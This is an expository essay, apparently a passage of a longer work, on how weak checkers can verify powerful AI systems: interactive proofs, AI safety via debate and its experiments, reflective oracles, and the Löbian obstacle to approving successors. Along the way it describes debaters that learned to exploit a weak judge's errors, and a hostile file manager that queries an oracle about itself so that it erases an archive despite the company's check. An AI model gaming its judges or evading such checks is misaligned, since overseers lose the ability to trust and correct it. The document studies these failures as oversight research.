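Properties other than halting may not survive even simple combinations of components. Suppose one component of the file manager moves large files to a temporary folder, and another empties that folder. Neither erases the archive if the archive starts in its usual place. But if the first runs before the second, it may move the archive to the temporary folder, and the second will then erase it. The developer can prevent this by proving that every component leaves the archive where it is. Melo and colleagues' theorem is consistent with such failures, because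 it covers only operations that preserve the wanted property. Finding suitable components and operations for an AI system is difficult, and apart from halting, Melo and colleagues offer only simple examples, such as a function that keeps a network's output between 0 and 1.

They further claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true if the system's inputs also have a fixed length. With inputs of L bits, a checker can run the system on all 2^L of them and apply the judge to each result. The claim is false if input length is unlimited. Every program in the total languages halts, but no checker can decide, for every such program, whether it always returns 0.

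Even with fixed lengths, the number of possible inputs soon becomes enormous. A message of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^800 possible values, or more than 10^240. An agent that reads one such message in each of ten rounds and then halts has 2^8,000 possible input sequences. Melo and colleagues accept that trying every input is impractical, and mention a method that divides the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves simply, but verifying neural networks is itself a hard problem.

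Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion doesn't require prediction. A judge examines each output as the system produces it, and a fixed harmless output replaces any that the judge rejects. This works for any system that halts, however powerful, provided the judge also halts and an acceptable replacement always exists. They say the main difficulty is defining the judge. For the file manager, a judge that examines one command at a time might approve moving the archive to the temporary folder and later approve emptying that folder, which would delete the archive.

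## Weak checkers that question a stronger system

With proof-carrying code, a small checker can verify a proof that it could not have found. Complexity theorists have studied how far this arrangement can go when the checker has very little time and the other side, called the *prover*, has unlimited computing power and may cheat. The checker doesn't have to trust the prover, which can be the target's supplier, the target itself or any other machine.

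### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Suppose the company wants to spread 1,000 programs over three servers so that no two conflicting programs share a server. There are 3^1000 possible assignments, and no known method finds a valid one quickly in every case. But if someone supplies an assignment, a checker can verify it by looking at each conflicting pair once.

The class NP contains the problems that work like this. *MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) defines a problem as being in NP if some polynomial-time checker accepts some certificate for every question whose answer is yes, and no certificate for any question whose answer is no. These two conditions are completeness and soundness again, applied to claims instead of targets. The definition does not limit the prover's power, because a wrong assignment contains the same conflict whoever wrote it.

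It also gives no guarantee when the answer is no. If every assignment fails, the prover can't show this by presenting one of them, and no known kind of short certificate would always prove it.

### Questions that the prover can't prepare for

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs*, in which the checker may flip coins and ask the prover questions but has a small chance of error. A common requirement is that the checker accepts a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and that no prover can make it accept a false one with probability above 1/3. Repeating the conversation makes both kinds of error as rare as desired.

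Ji and colleagues illustrate the gain with two networks of points joined by lines. If relabelling the points of one network can turn it into the other, the relabelling is a certificate that they are the same. No one knows a short certificate that works for every pair of different networks, but a conversation can establish the difference:

1. The checker secretly picks one of the two networks with a coin flip and shuffles its labels at random.
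2. It sends the shuffled network to the prover.
3. The prover has to answer which of the two networks it came from.

If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the checker shuffled. If they are the same, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either, so even an all-powerful prover is right only half the time. A prover that falsely claims they are different has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds. The checker never learns where the networks differ. Its evidence is that the prover keeps answering correctly, which would be very unlikely if the networks were the same.

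### The sum-check protocol

The *sum-check protocol* applies to far more problems. It lets a checker verify the sum of a polynomial's values over a huge number of inputs after computing the polynomial at only one point.

Let g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y, with all arithmetic modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 is kept. A prover claims that the values of g add up to 10 when x and y each run over 0 and 1. The claim is true, since the four values are 0, 3, 1 and 6. A checker could easily add four numbers, but each extra variable doubles the number of values, so 100 variables would give 2^100 of them.

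Instead, the checker asks for the sum with x left as a variable. The honest prover adds g(X, 0) and g(X, 1) and sends 4X + 3. At X = 0 and X = 1 this gives 3 and 7, which add up to the claimed 10. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and works out that 4X + 3 is 23 at X = 5. The prover therefore has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 23. It sends g(5, Y), which is 5 + 13Y. At Y = 0 and Y = 1 this gives 5 and 18, which add up to 23. The checker picks another random number, say 2, and works out that 5 + 13Y is 31 at Y = 2. It then computes g(5, 2) = 5 + 20 + 6 = 31 itself and accepts because the two values match.

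A prover that claims a total of 11 can't send the line 4X + 3, because that line's values add up to 10. The table shows one attempt to cheat with a different line.

| Step | Claimed total 10 | Claimed total 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's first line | 4X + 3 | 5X + 3 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
| Its value at the challenge x = 5 | 23 | 28 |
| Prover's second line | 5 + 13Y | 5 + 18Y |
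| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 18 = 23 | 5 + 23 = 28 |
| Its value at the challenge y = 2 | 31 | 41 |
| g(5, 2), computed by the checker | 31 | 31 |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

Two different lines modulo 101 meet at one point at most. The false line 5X + 3 meets the true line 4X + 3 only at X = 0, so any other challenge leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The second round works the same way, so a false total passes both rounds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives the general bound: add the polynomial's degrees in each variable, then divide by the size of the number system. With 100 variables of degree 1 and a prime near 10^18 in place of 101, the bound is about 10^-16.

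The prover has to send each line before it receives the challenge. If it had the first challenge, 5, in advance, it could send 60X + 26, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11 and whose value at 5 is the correct 23. The checker also has to reject any polynomial of too high a degree, because a higher-degree curve could meet the true line at many points.

According to MIT's *The power of interactive proof systems*, the checker's work in each round depends on the polynomial's degree, not on the number of values in the sum. The prover's work grows exponentially with the number of variables. The checker sends only random numbers and keeps no secrets, unlike the checker in the example with the shuffled networks.

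### From sums to programs with limited memory

We can use a sum to count the inputs that make a logical formula true. Replacing "a and b" with a × b, and "not a" with 1 − a, turns the formula into a polynomial that is 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false. Adding up the polynomial's values over all inputs of 0s and 1s gives the count. Modulo a large enough prime, a total of zero means that no input makes the formula true. So a short conversation can convince a checker that all 3^1000 ways of assigning the programs to servers fail.

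Adi Shamir built on this method to prove that every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, has an interactive proof. No other problems have one, because a machine with that much memory can go through every possible conversation, reusing the same memory, and calculate the best prover's chance of success. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE.

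Whether a target with m bits of memory ever prints X is a PSPACE problem. Simulating the target can take 2^m steps, but Shamir's theorem implies that a checker questioning a prover needs only time polynomial in m and the length of the target's text to become convinced that the target never prints X. This doesn't contradict the diagonal argument, because the target doesn't have enough memory to run the checker and the prover together.

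The company still needs a prover. If nobody has a better method than simulation, a prover for a 100-bit target would take forty thousand years, as long as the brute-force checker. Cryptographers have designed protocols whose provers run in a reasonable time if the original computation does. Some of these protocols are secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that these are already in wide use.

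### Two provers who can't confer

A checker can verify even more if it questions two provers that can't communicate once the questions begin. Ji and colleagues give an example in which the provers claim there is a way to divide a network's points into two groups so that at least 90% of the lines run between the groups. The checker knows that either this is true or no division achieves more than 60%. It picks a line at random and sends each prover one of the line's two ends, also at random. Each prover answers with a group. The answers must match if both provers received the same point, and differ otherwise.

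If the claim is true, the provers can agree on a good division beforehand and pass at least 95% of the time. If the claim is false, they pass at most 90% of the time, and repeating the test reveals the difference. The checker reads two bits per test and never sees the division. A single prover that saw both questions could pass every time without choosing a division.

László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that two such provers can convince a polynomial-time checker of anything that has an exponentially long certificate. In their result, the provers can share a plan and random numbers, but provers might also share entangled particles. Measurements on entangled particles can agree in ways that no shared plan could produce, though the provers can't use them to send messages. In one simple game, each prover receives a random bit and answers with a bit. They win if their answers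 differ when both received bits are 1 and match otherwise. They can win at most 75% of the time with a shared plan, but about 85% with entanglement.

Ji and colleagues proved that entanglement between the provers makes the checker far stronger, although one might expect it to make cheating easier. For any program, they construct a game that entangled provers can win every time if the program halts, and at most half the time if it doesn't. The checker's running time is polynomial in the length of the program's text, however long the program runs. Theorists write this result as MIP* = RE, where RE is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a program can eventually confirm.

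The construction uses a numbered series of games. In game n, the checker runs the program for n steps and accepts if the program halts. Otherwise it plays a compressed version of game 2^n. Compressing the games is the hard part of the proof. The checker in a compressed game does exponentially less work, partly because it makes the provers generate questions themselves by measuring their entangled particles. It then tests whether they did so properly.

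If the program halts after T steps, the provers can win every game from number T onwards. They can then win the earlier games that lead to these, down to game 1. If the program never halts, each game only leads to a later one, and every compression increases the entanglement that the provers need, so no finite amount is enough for them to win more than half the time.

With the game, the checker no longer has to read the record of the run, which may be far too long for it. But the entanglement the provers need grows with the program's running time, so nobody could play the game for a program that counts to 10^99. Ji and colleagues have since used language models to formalise the main statement in the proof assistant Lean.

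### Why this doesn't extend to "never halts"

The company wants evidence that its file manager never prints X, which is like wanting evidence that a program never halts. No game can provide that evidence for every program that never halts if the provers use the entanglement that Ji and colleagues assume. A machine can search through strategies with more and more entanglement and calculate how often each one wins. If the provers can win a game, the search eventually finds a strategy that does almost as well. A game for "never halts" would therefore let an ordinary machine recognise every program that never halts, which no machine can do.

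This argument depends on the mathematical model of entanglement. In the *tensor-product model*, which Ji and colleagues use, each prover has its own part of the shared system. In the *commuting-operator model*, both provers measure the same system, which may be infinite, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements doesn't affect the results. For finite systems, the two models are equivalent.

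Lin (2025) proved in *MIPco=coRE* that the result reverses in the commuting-operator model. Provers can now convince a polynomial-time checker that a program never halts, but can no longer convince it that a program halts. This is because a known algorithm computes better and better upper bounds on how often such provers can win. A machine can eventually detect that the provers can't win a game, but it may search forever for a winning strategy. To prove the rest, Lin showed that the compression method also works in this model.

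Lin's proof has been peer reviewed. CWI's *Best Student Paper Award for Breakthrough in Quantum Complexity* reports that it won the best student paper award at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Ji and colleagues, who had left the question open, now cite Lin as having resolved it.

The company can't use the result because it would need provers that may not exist. For some programs that never halt, the winning strategy must use an infinite system that no finite one can approximate, since the search through finite strategies would otherwise find it. Nobody knows whether nature contains such systems. An experiment could in principle find out, using a game that provers can win in the commuting-operator model but not in the tensor-product model. Ji and colleagues roughly guess that the game would need up to about 10^20 questions and answers, and Lin considers the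 experiment impractical. The checker would still be safe to use with ordinary entangled provers. They couldn't get a halting program accepted more than half the time, because every tensor-product strategy is also possible in the commuting-operator model, where the same limit holds.

### Debate

The gap in power between checker and prover resembles the gap between a person and an AI system that can do things the person can't. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through a contest in which two systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and each system learns to win.

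One example is counting the primes below 2^100. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, Bob again names a wrong part, and after about 100 rounds a single number is left. Apart from some additions, the judge only has to test whether that number is prime. Alice's best strategy is to give the right total at the start.

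Irving and colleagues prove that debates of polynomial length can settle every problem in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge, if both sides play optimally. The turns correspond to alternating quantifiers, as in the arithmetical hierarchy but with statements of limited length. Alice can win if she has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge sides with her. With one debater making one statement, the judge would be checking NP certificates.

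Irving and colleagues describe these results as "analogies only". The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who applies a fixed rule without mistakes. For real systems, the proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question for each setting. In a first test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

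### Human judgement as an oracle

Chen and colleagues explain why safety researchers wanted a second prover, even though a single interactive prover also reaches PSPACE. The single-prover sum-check protocol ends with the checker computing g(5, 2), although x and y were only supposed to be 0 or 1. If g depends on a person's yes-or-no judgements, no one can compute it at 5, because the person is an oracle, which answers questions but has no formula to extend. A debate between two provers ends with an ordinary question that the person can answer.

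In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater might need exponential time to refute a lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives protocols in which the honest side needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem. The number of human judgements stays fixed as the computation grows. For example, a person checking a legal contract would need to read only a fixed number of sentences, whatever the contract's length. The results also cover people whose answers vary at random. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of the transcript a judge has to consult, and proves that for any problem efficient debates can decide, this amount need only grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

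Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two AI systems with the same abilities, one of them truthful, and that these conditions may not hold in practice. They look for protocols with only one prover. An earlier result rules out a general solution, because if a conclusion depends on all of many unpredictable oracle answers (such as human judgements), the checker has to verify each one. But if the conclusion stays the same whenever at most 1% of the answers are wrong, the checker can test a random sample. In one of their protocols, the number of human judgements is about 100 times a constant, however many the full computation would use. This protocol is secure only against provers that can't break its cryptography.

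*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a person who questions a single language model. The person accepts a claim only because it passes checks, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through. Since the model's answers can influence which question comes next, the bound has to hold no matter what has been said so far.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

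Debate can fail even when the honest side knows that the other side is wrong. Suppose debater A claims that a 600-digit number is prime because it has no factor in any of a thousand ranges. Debater B runs a fast test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't find its factors. To win, B has to name a range that contains a factor, but finding one may take longer than either debater has. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

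In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), A still breaks the problem into smaller claims, but B now estimates the probability that each one is right, and A chooses an estimate to dispute. If A can't tell the false claim from the true ones, it can't reliably pick the estimate that is most wrong, so B can defend itself without finding the flaw.

The protocol needs the conclusion to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims make little difference to it. A conclusion that needs a thousand independent claims to be true is not stable, because if each claim is 99.9% likely instead of certain, the probability that all of them are true falls to about 37%. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that the protocol returns no answer when the conclusion is unstable, so instability doesn't lead to false approvals. The protocol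 is of little use if this happens often. The sketch also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough.

According to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the proof that honest provers succeed assumes that the prover can estimate probabilities accurately, so that it knows which claim to pursue. The open problems AISI lists include weakening this assumption and bringing back counterarguments, which the new protocol gave up.

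### Tests with human and AI judges

Experiments have tested judges that make mistakes instead of the fixed rule used in the theorems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 human judgements. People chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one of the statements.

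This supports the claim that debate helps people correct false beliefs, but the judges were still wrong in more than 40% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Weighted voting by several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker AI models gave mixed results as judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall may have been due to chance.

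*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. One AI model proposed a solution, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairings. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

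Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison of four ways to oversee a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four succeeded less often as the gap in ability grew. The theorems don't include this decline, because their judge follows a fixed rule that a stronger debater can't persuade it to abandon. Carro and colleagues report that debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge's errors. In another study they cite, training by debate led to less *reward hacking* (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than a standard method that uses AI feedback.

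### One answer to one question

Even with a perfect judge, these methods verify only one answer to one well-posed question. The sum-check protocol, for example, establishes that a particular sum is 10, but not whether the prover will be truthful about the next sum. The checker doesn't need to know that in advance, because it can run the protocol again.

With a prover's help, a weak checker can verify a claim about everything a program will do if someone can state it as a well-defined question in PSPACE. "No message of 800 bits makes this program print X within a million steps" covers an enormous number of messages, but it is a single question about a finite text and belongs to PSPACE, so a prover with enough time could convince a weak checker of it if it is true. "This program never prints X, with unlimited memory" is just as exact, but no kind of prover known to physics could convince a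 checker of it in every case where it is true. "This program will never harm the company" isn't well-defined until someone defines harm. If harm means whatever a human judge would call harmful, a debate can at best establish what that judge would conclude.

The question must also cover any instructions or updates the program will receive later. For systems that act in the world, Irving and colleagues suggest debating each action separately. If the file manager proposes moving the archive to the temporary folder, an opposing debater could warn the judge that another component will empty the folder, but only if the debater foresees this.

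Training through debate is supposed to produce a system that stays honest when nobody is debating it. Under the 2025 safety case sketch, developers therefore have to defend several claims besides the correctness of the debate protocol. One is that the system will keep behaving similarly once it is in use. The theorems about debate don't address this claim, so developers would have to support it with evidence about the trained system.

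## Equally powerful machines that reason about each other

In a debate, two equally capable systems argue before a judge, and neither has to predict what the other will do. If there is no judge and two equally powerful machines check each other, each has to predict the other's behavior. Whether both can succeed or at most one can depends on what each machine does with its prediction.

### Matching and differing

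In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices are the same, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two deterministic programs that play this game with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of each other's text. Call them Matcher and Differ, and suppose each correctly predicts the other's choice. If Differ chooses heads, Matcher predicts this and chooses heads too. But Differ predicts Matcher's choice and so chooses tails, which contradicts its choice of heads. Starting from tails leads to a similar contradiction, so at least one of the programs must fail to predict the other.

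If both programs try to predict by simulation, neither finishes, because Matcher simulates Differ simulating Matcher, and so on. A time limit ends the regress but favours the program with more time, which can simulate the other to the end. Giving both programs a halting oracle doesn't help, because the oracle works only for programs without an oracle, and each opponent now has one. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who observed that a universal Turing machine can predict its opponents' behaviour, but can't do so perfectly while also taking part in the game.

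### Wolpert's inference devices

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a general form of this result that does not depend on how the machines work. The proof starts from the set of all possible histories of the universe. An *inference device* has a setup, which includes the question and any information the device receives, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. Both are facts about the history, because the device is part of the universe. The device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" in every history with that setup.

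One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion, which requires being able to answer both "Is the other's conclusion yes?" and "Is the other's conclusion no?" correctly. It answers the first correctly by reaching the same conclusion as the other device, and the second by reaching the opposite conclusion. It therefore has one setup that makes it a Matcher and another that makes it a Differ.

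Two devices cannot infer each other if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If they could, there would be a contradiction when the first device was in its matching setup, which guarantees that their conclusions are the same, and the second was in its differing setup, which guarantees that their conclusions differ.

Wolpert illustrates the theorem with a grid. Each cell has a purple and a yellow particle, each pointing up or down. The purple device's setup is a row, and its conclusion is the direction of the purple particle in the actual cell. The yellow device's setup is a column, and its conclusion is the direction of the yellow particle in that cell. The table shows whether the two particles point the same way in each cell of a small grid.

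| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Same | Same | Same |
| Row 2 | Opposite | Opposite | Opposite |
| Row 3 | Same | Opposite | Same |

The purple device can infer the yellow one because their conclusions always match in row 1 and always differ in row 2. The yellow device cannot infer the purple one, because it would need one column containing only "same" and another containing only "opposite". Every column crosses rows 1 and 2 and so contains both words, however large the grid.

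The theorem holds under any laws of physics and would hold even for devices with oracles. It also covers devices that observe or remember instead of predicting, because the definition does not require the conclusion to come before the event. No device can infer itself either. A device asked "Will your answer be no?" is wrong whether it answers yes or no, even if somebody has stored the right answer in it beforehand.

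But the theorem still allows one device to infer the other, and it depends on a strict definition of inference. Two devices that always report the reading of the same thermometer will always agree, so knowing one's conclusion is enough to know the other's. They fail to infer each other in Wolpert's sense only because neither has a setup that guarantees its conclusion will be the opposite of the other's.

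Wolpert also defines *strong inference*, in which one device can bring about any setup of another and infer what the other concludes from it. He proves that no two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups are not independent. He presents strong inference as the counterpart of universal computation, but any two universal Turing machines can simulate each other.

### Oracles that may answer at random

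Game theorists usually resolve Matching Pennies by letting the players randomise. If each player chooses heads with probability one half, neither can do better by changing its strategy, so the pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*. Even a player that knows the other's probabilities exactly cannot exploit them.

Fallenstein and colleagues apply this idea to checkers. Their *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that may flip coins and may query the same oracle. A query consists of a program M, which is certain to stop and return 0 or 1, and a threshold p. It asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p, and the oracle follows three rules:

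- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

When the oracle answers at random, separate queries get independent answers, even if they are about the same program and threshold. The third rule is enough to avoid the contradiction in the diagonal argument. The following program asks the oracle about itself and does the opposite:

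```
opposite:
    if oracle(opposite, 1/2) = 1:
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. Then `opposite` returns 1 with probability 1 − q. The table compares some values of q with what the rules require.

| Probability that the oracle answers 1 | Probability that `opposite` returns 1 | Answer the rules require | Consistent? |
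|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Always 1 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Always 1 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Always 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | Always 0 | No |

If q is below one half, `opposite` is more likely than not to return 1, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which contradicts q being below one half. If q is above one half, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, which is also a contradiction. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip (q = 1/2). An oracle that never randomises is limited to the first and last rows, and neither is consistent.

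Even if an oracle can answer consistently about one program, it may not be able to satisfy the rules for all programs at once, because its answer about one program may change what another does. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle that satisfies the rules for all programs exists. For some finite sets of queries, they give an elementary proof that converts the queries into a game. The players' probabilities in any Nash equilibrium supply the oracle's answers.

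Fallenstein and colleagues show that if each player in a game asks a reflective oracle which choice has the higher expected payoff and follows the answer, the players always play a Nash equilibrium. They also show that every Nash equilibrium of such a game arises from some reflective oracle. In Matching Pennies, for example, Matcher is in effect asking the oracle whether Differ chooses heads with a probability greater than one half. If Differ did, Matcher would always choose heads, Differ would then always choose tails, and the first assumption would be false. The only consistent outcome is that both choose heads half the time.

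### What a randomised answer leaves out

With a reflective oracle, the company could ask whether a file manager erases the archive with a probability greater than the risk it is willing to accept, say one in a thousand. An answer of 0 would mean that the probability is at most one in a thousand, even if the file manager can query the same oracle.

A hostile file manager could send the oracle the same query about itself and erase the archive whenever the answer is 0. The oracle must then answer 0 with a probability of exactly one in a thousand, which is also the probability that the file manager erases the archive. The company gets a correct bound on the risk, but it can't tell from the oracle's answer what will happen in the next run. The company's query and the file manager's query get independent answers, so the file manager may erase the archive whether or not the company's query led to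 approval.

The oracle can verify less about a program that might run forever. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extends the definition to such programs by letting the oracle treat an endless run as if it had returned 0 or 1. To check whether a target would print X, one can alter it to return 1 if it would and run forever otherwise. If the original prints X, the oracle must answer 1 at any threshold below 1, but if the original never prints X, the oracle may give either answer. An answer of 0 at such a threshold therefore shows that the original is harmless, while an answer of 1 is inconclusive.

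Leike and colleagues prove that no program can decide halting with every reflective oracle. The proof uses their result that an ordinary program can compute some reflective oracle *in the limit*. Such a program keeps revising its estimates of the oracle's probabilities, like the ordinary machine that revises its verdict on a target. Each estimate approaches the correct value, but nobody can tell in general how close it is.

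The program that does this builds the oracle from finite pieces. At stage k it looks for answers to the first k queries, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2^−k. It tests a proposed set of answers by running the programs in those queries for k steps and checking whether their outputs contradict the answers. If they do, it goes back and tries another set. Each stage has only finitely many sets, and because a reflective oracle exists, at least one chain of sets from one stage to the next never leads to a contradiction. The search therefore eventually settles on such a chain.

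No program can decide halting with every reflective oracle. If one could, it would work with the oracle that an ordinary program computes in the limit. It could determine whether a provisional value will ever change by more than a given amount, so a machine could use it to compute how likely the oracle was to answer 1 to a question about that same machine. The machine could then return the less likely value every time. Because its behaviour would not be random, the oracle's rules would require a definite answer about it, and the machine would make that answer false. Leike and colleagues add that a similar argument shows that no ordinary program computes a reflective oracle exactly.

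### Learning to predict an equal

Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to study agents that don't know each other's programs and must learn from experience. A *Bayesian* agent starts with a probability for each strategy the others might follow, and updates these probabilities as it observes them. It can learn to predict the others if it gave their actual strategies some positive probability at the start. This condition is hard to meet when the others are also Bayesian agents, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it predicts.

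For example, suppose two agents repeatedly decide whether to cooperate, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same type, so each agent's actual behaviour is among the possibilities that the other considered. If each agent also considers that the other might always copy its last move, its best response may be a strategy to which the other gave no probability.

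With a reflective oracle, the list can include every strategy that an ordinary program can follow, as well as the best responses to beliefs about the whole list. Leike and colleagues show that this alone does not ensure that agents learn to act well, because an agent may avoid an action that it wrongly believes to be disastrous and so never discover its mistake. Agents that use *Thompson sampling* pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and act on it for a while. They explore enough to avoid this problem, and in the long run they come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

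In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extend these results to agents with more than two possible actions. They also correct the 2016 paper, which they say did not fully solve the original 1993 version of the problem. Their new constructions include an agent whose beliefs contain a consistent prediction of its own behaviour. All their strategies are computable in the limit, but the results establish only what happens eventually, and an ordinary machine could need any amount of time to get close.

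### Löb's theorem

A proof can show what a program will do without simulating it step by step, so two machines that reason by proof might avoid the regress that stops Matcher and Differ. Their proofs may still have to refer to each other, which is the situation Löb's theorem describes.

Let S be a proof system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and let □p mean "S proves p". S can express this statement because a proof is a finite text that a program can check. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that S proves □p → p ("if S proves p, then p is true") only if S proves p.

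*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann hypothesis to explain why Löb's theorem is surprising. Nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true, but it seems safe to claim that if a proof system S proves it, then it is true. Yet if S could prove that claim, S would also prove the hypothesis, and would have proved something false if the hypothesis were false. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes □p → p as one proof system's trust in another (here, in itself) about p. By Löb's theorem, a system can trust itself about a statement only when it can prove that statement anyway.

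The proof uses a statement ψ that refers to itself, much as a program can contain its own text. ψ is equivalent to "if S proves ψ, then p". Assume that S proves □p → p. S can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that S proves ψ. By the definition of ψ, S then also proves □ψ → p.
2. S can check its own proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ as well. Combining this with step 1, it proves p.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that □ψ implies □p. By assumption, □p implies p. So □ψ implies p.
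4. Step 3 is exactly what ψ states, so S has now proved ψ.
5. S can check that proof, so it proves □ψ. By step 3, it proves p.

If p is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □p → p means that S does not prove 0 = 1, in other words, that S is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### Approving a successor

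Suppose the company's file manager, version 1, performs an action only if it has a proof in S that the action is harmless. A programmer offers version 2, which finds proofs faster but uses the same system S and rule. Installing version 2 is also an action, so version 1 needs a proof that every action version 2 takes will be harmless.

Version 1 can prove from version 2's code that version 2 performs only actions that S proves harmless. It must also prove that if S proves an action harmless, the action is harmless. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this implication only for actions that it can already prove harmless. Version 1 would therefore have to check each action that version 2 might take, which is the work version 2 was installed to do.

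Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called this the *Löbian obstacle*. Their agents "tile" if each approves the construction of a very similar successor, in a repeating pattern. The obstacle arises even though version 2 is no more powerful than version 1, since both accept exactly the same proofs. It arises even if everything S proves is true, in which case version 2 will never take a harmful action. A person who accepts S can see this at once, but version 1 can't, because it may act only on what S proves.

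Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote about the problem in 2015 as part of what they called *Vingean reflection*. According to MIRI, the aim is for an agent to reason reliably about its future versions, even far more intelligent ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that an agent should be able to trust its future self to pursue its goals without predicting exactly how. People do this when they make a rough plan and leave the details for later.

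One remedy is to give version 1 a stronger proof system than version 2. Version 1 could use S together with the axiom that everything S proves is true, and it could then approve a version 2 that uses S alone. But version 2 can approve only a version 3 that uses something weaker than S, so the sequence of agents needs weaker and weaker theories, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out. If the company adds ten successive axioms of this kind, the method works for ten generations. However, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

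A developer could also make agents approve similar successors without any proof that the successors reason correctly. *Embedded Agency* reports that such agents tend to be consistent but untrustworthy, and may put off a task forever. Suppose each version of the file manager must ensure that somebody eventually backs up the archive. Version 1 can leave the backup to version 2, trusting it to get the job done, and version 2 can leave it to version 3. If every version does this, the archive is never backed up. Researchers call this the *procrastination paradox*.

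*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent only propose actions and supply proofs, while the first agent checks each proof and carries out the action itself. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. The drawback is that the original program always remains in charge and has to check every proposal.

Several researchers have replaced proof with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents approve similar successors. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. According to *Embedded Agency*, earlier work on Vingean reflection covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those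 that aim for a result that is good enough.

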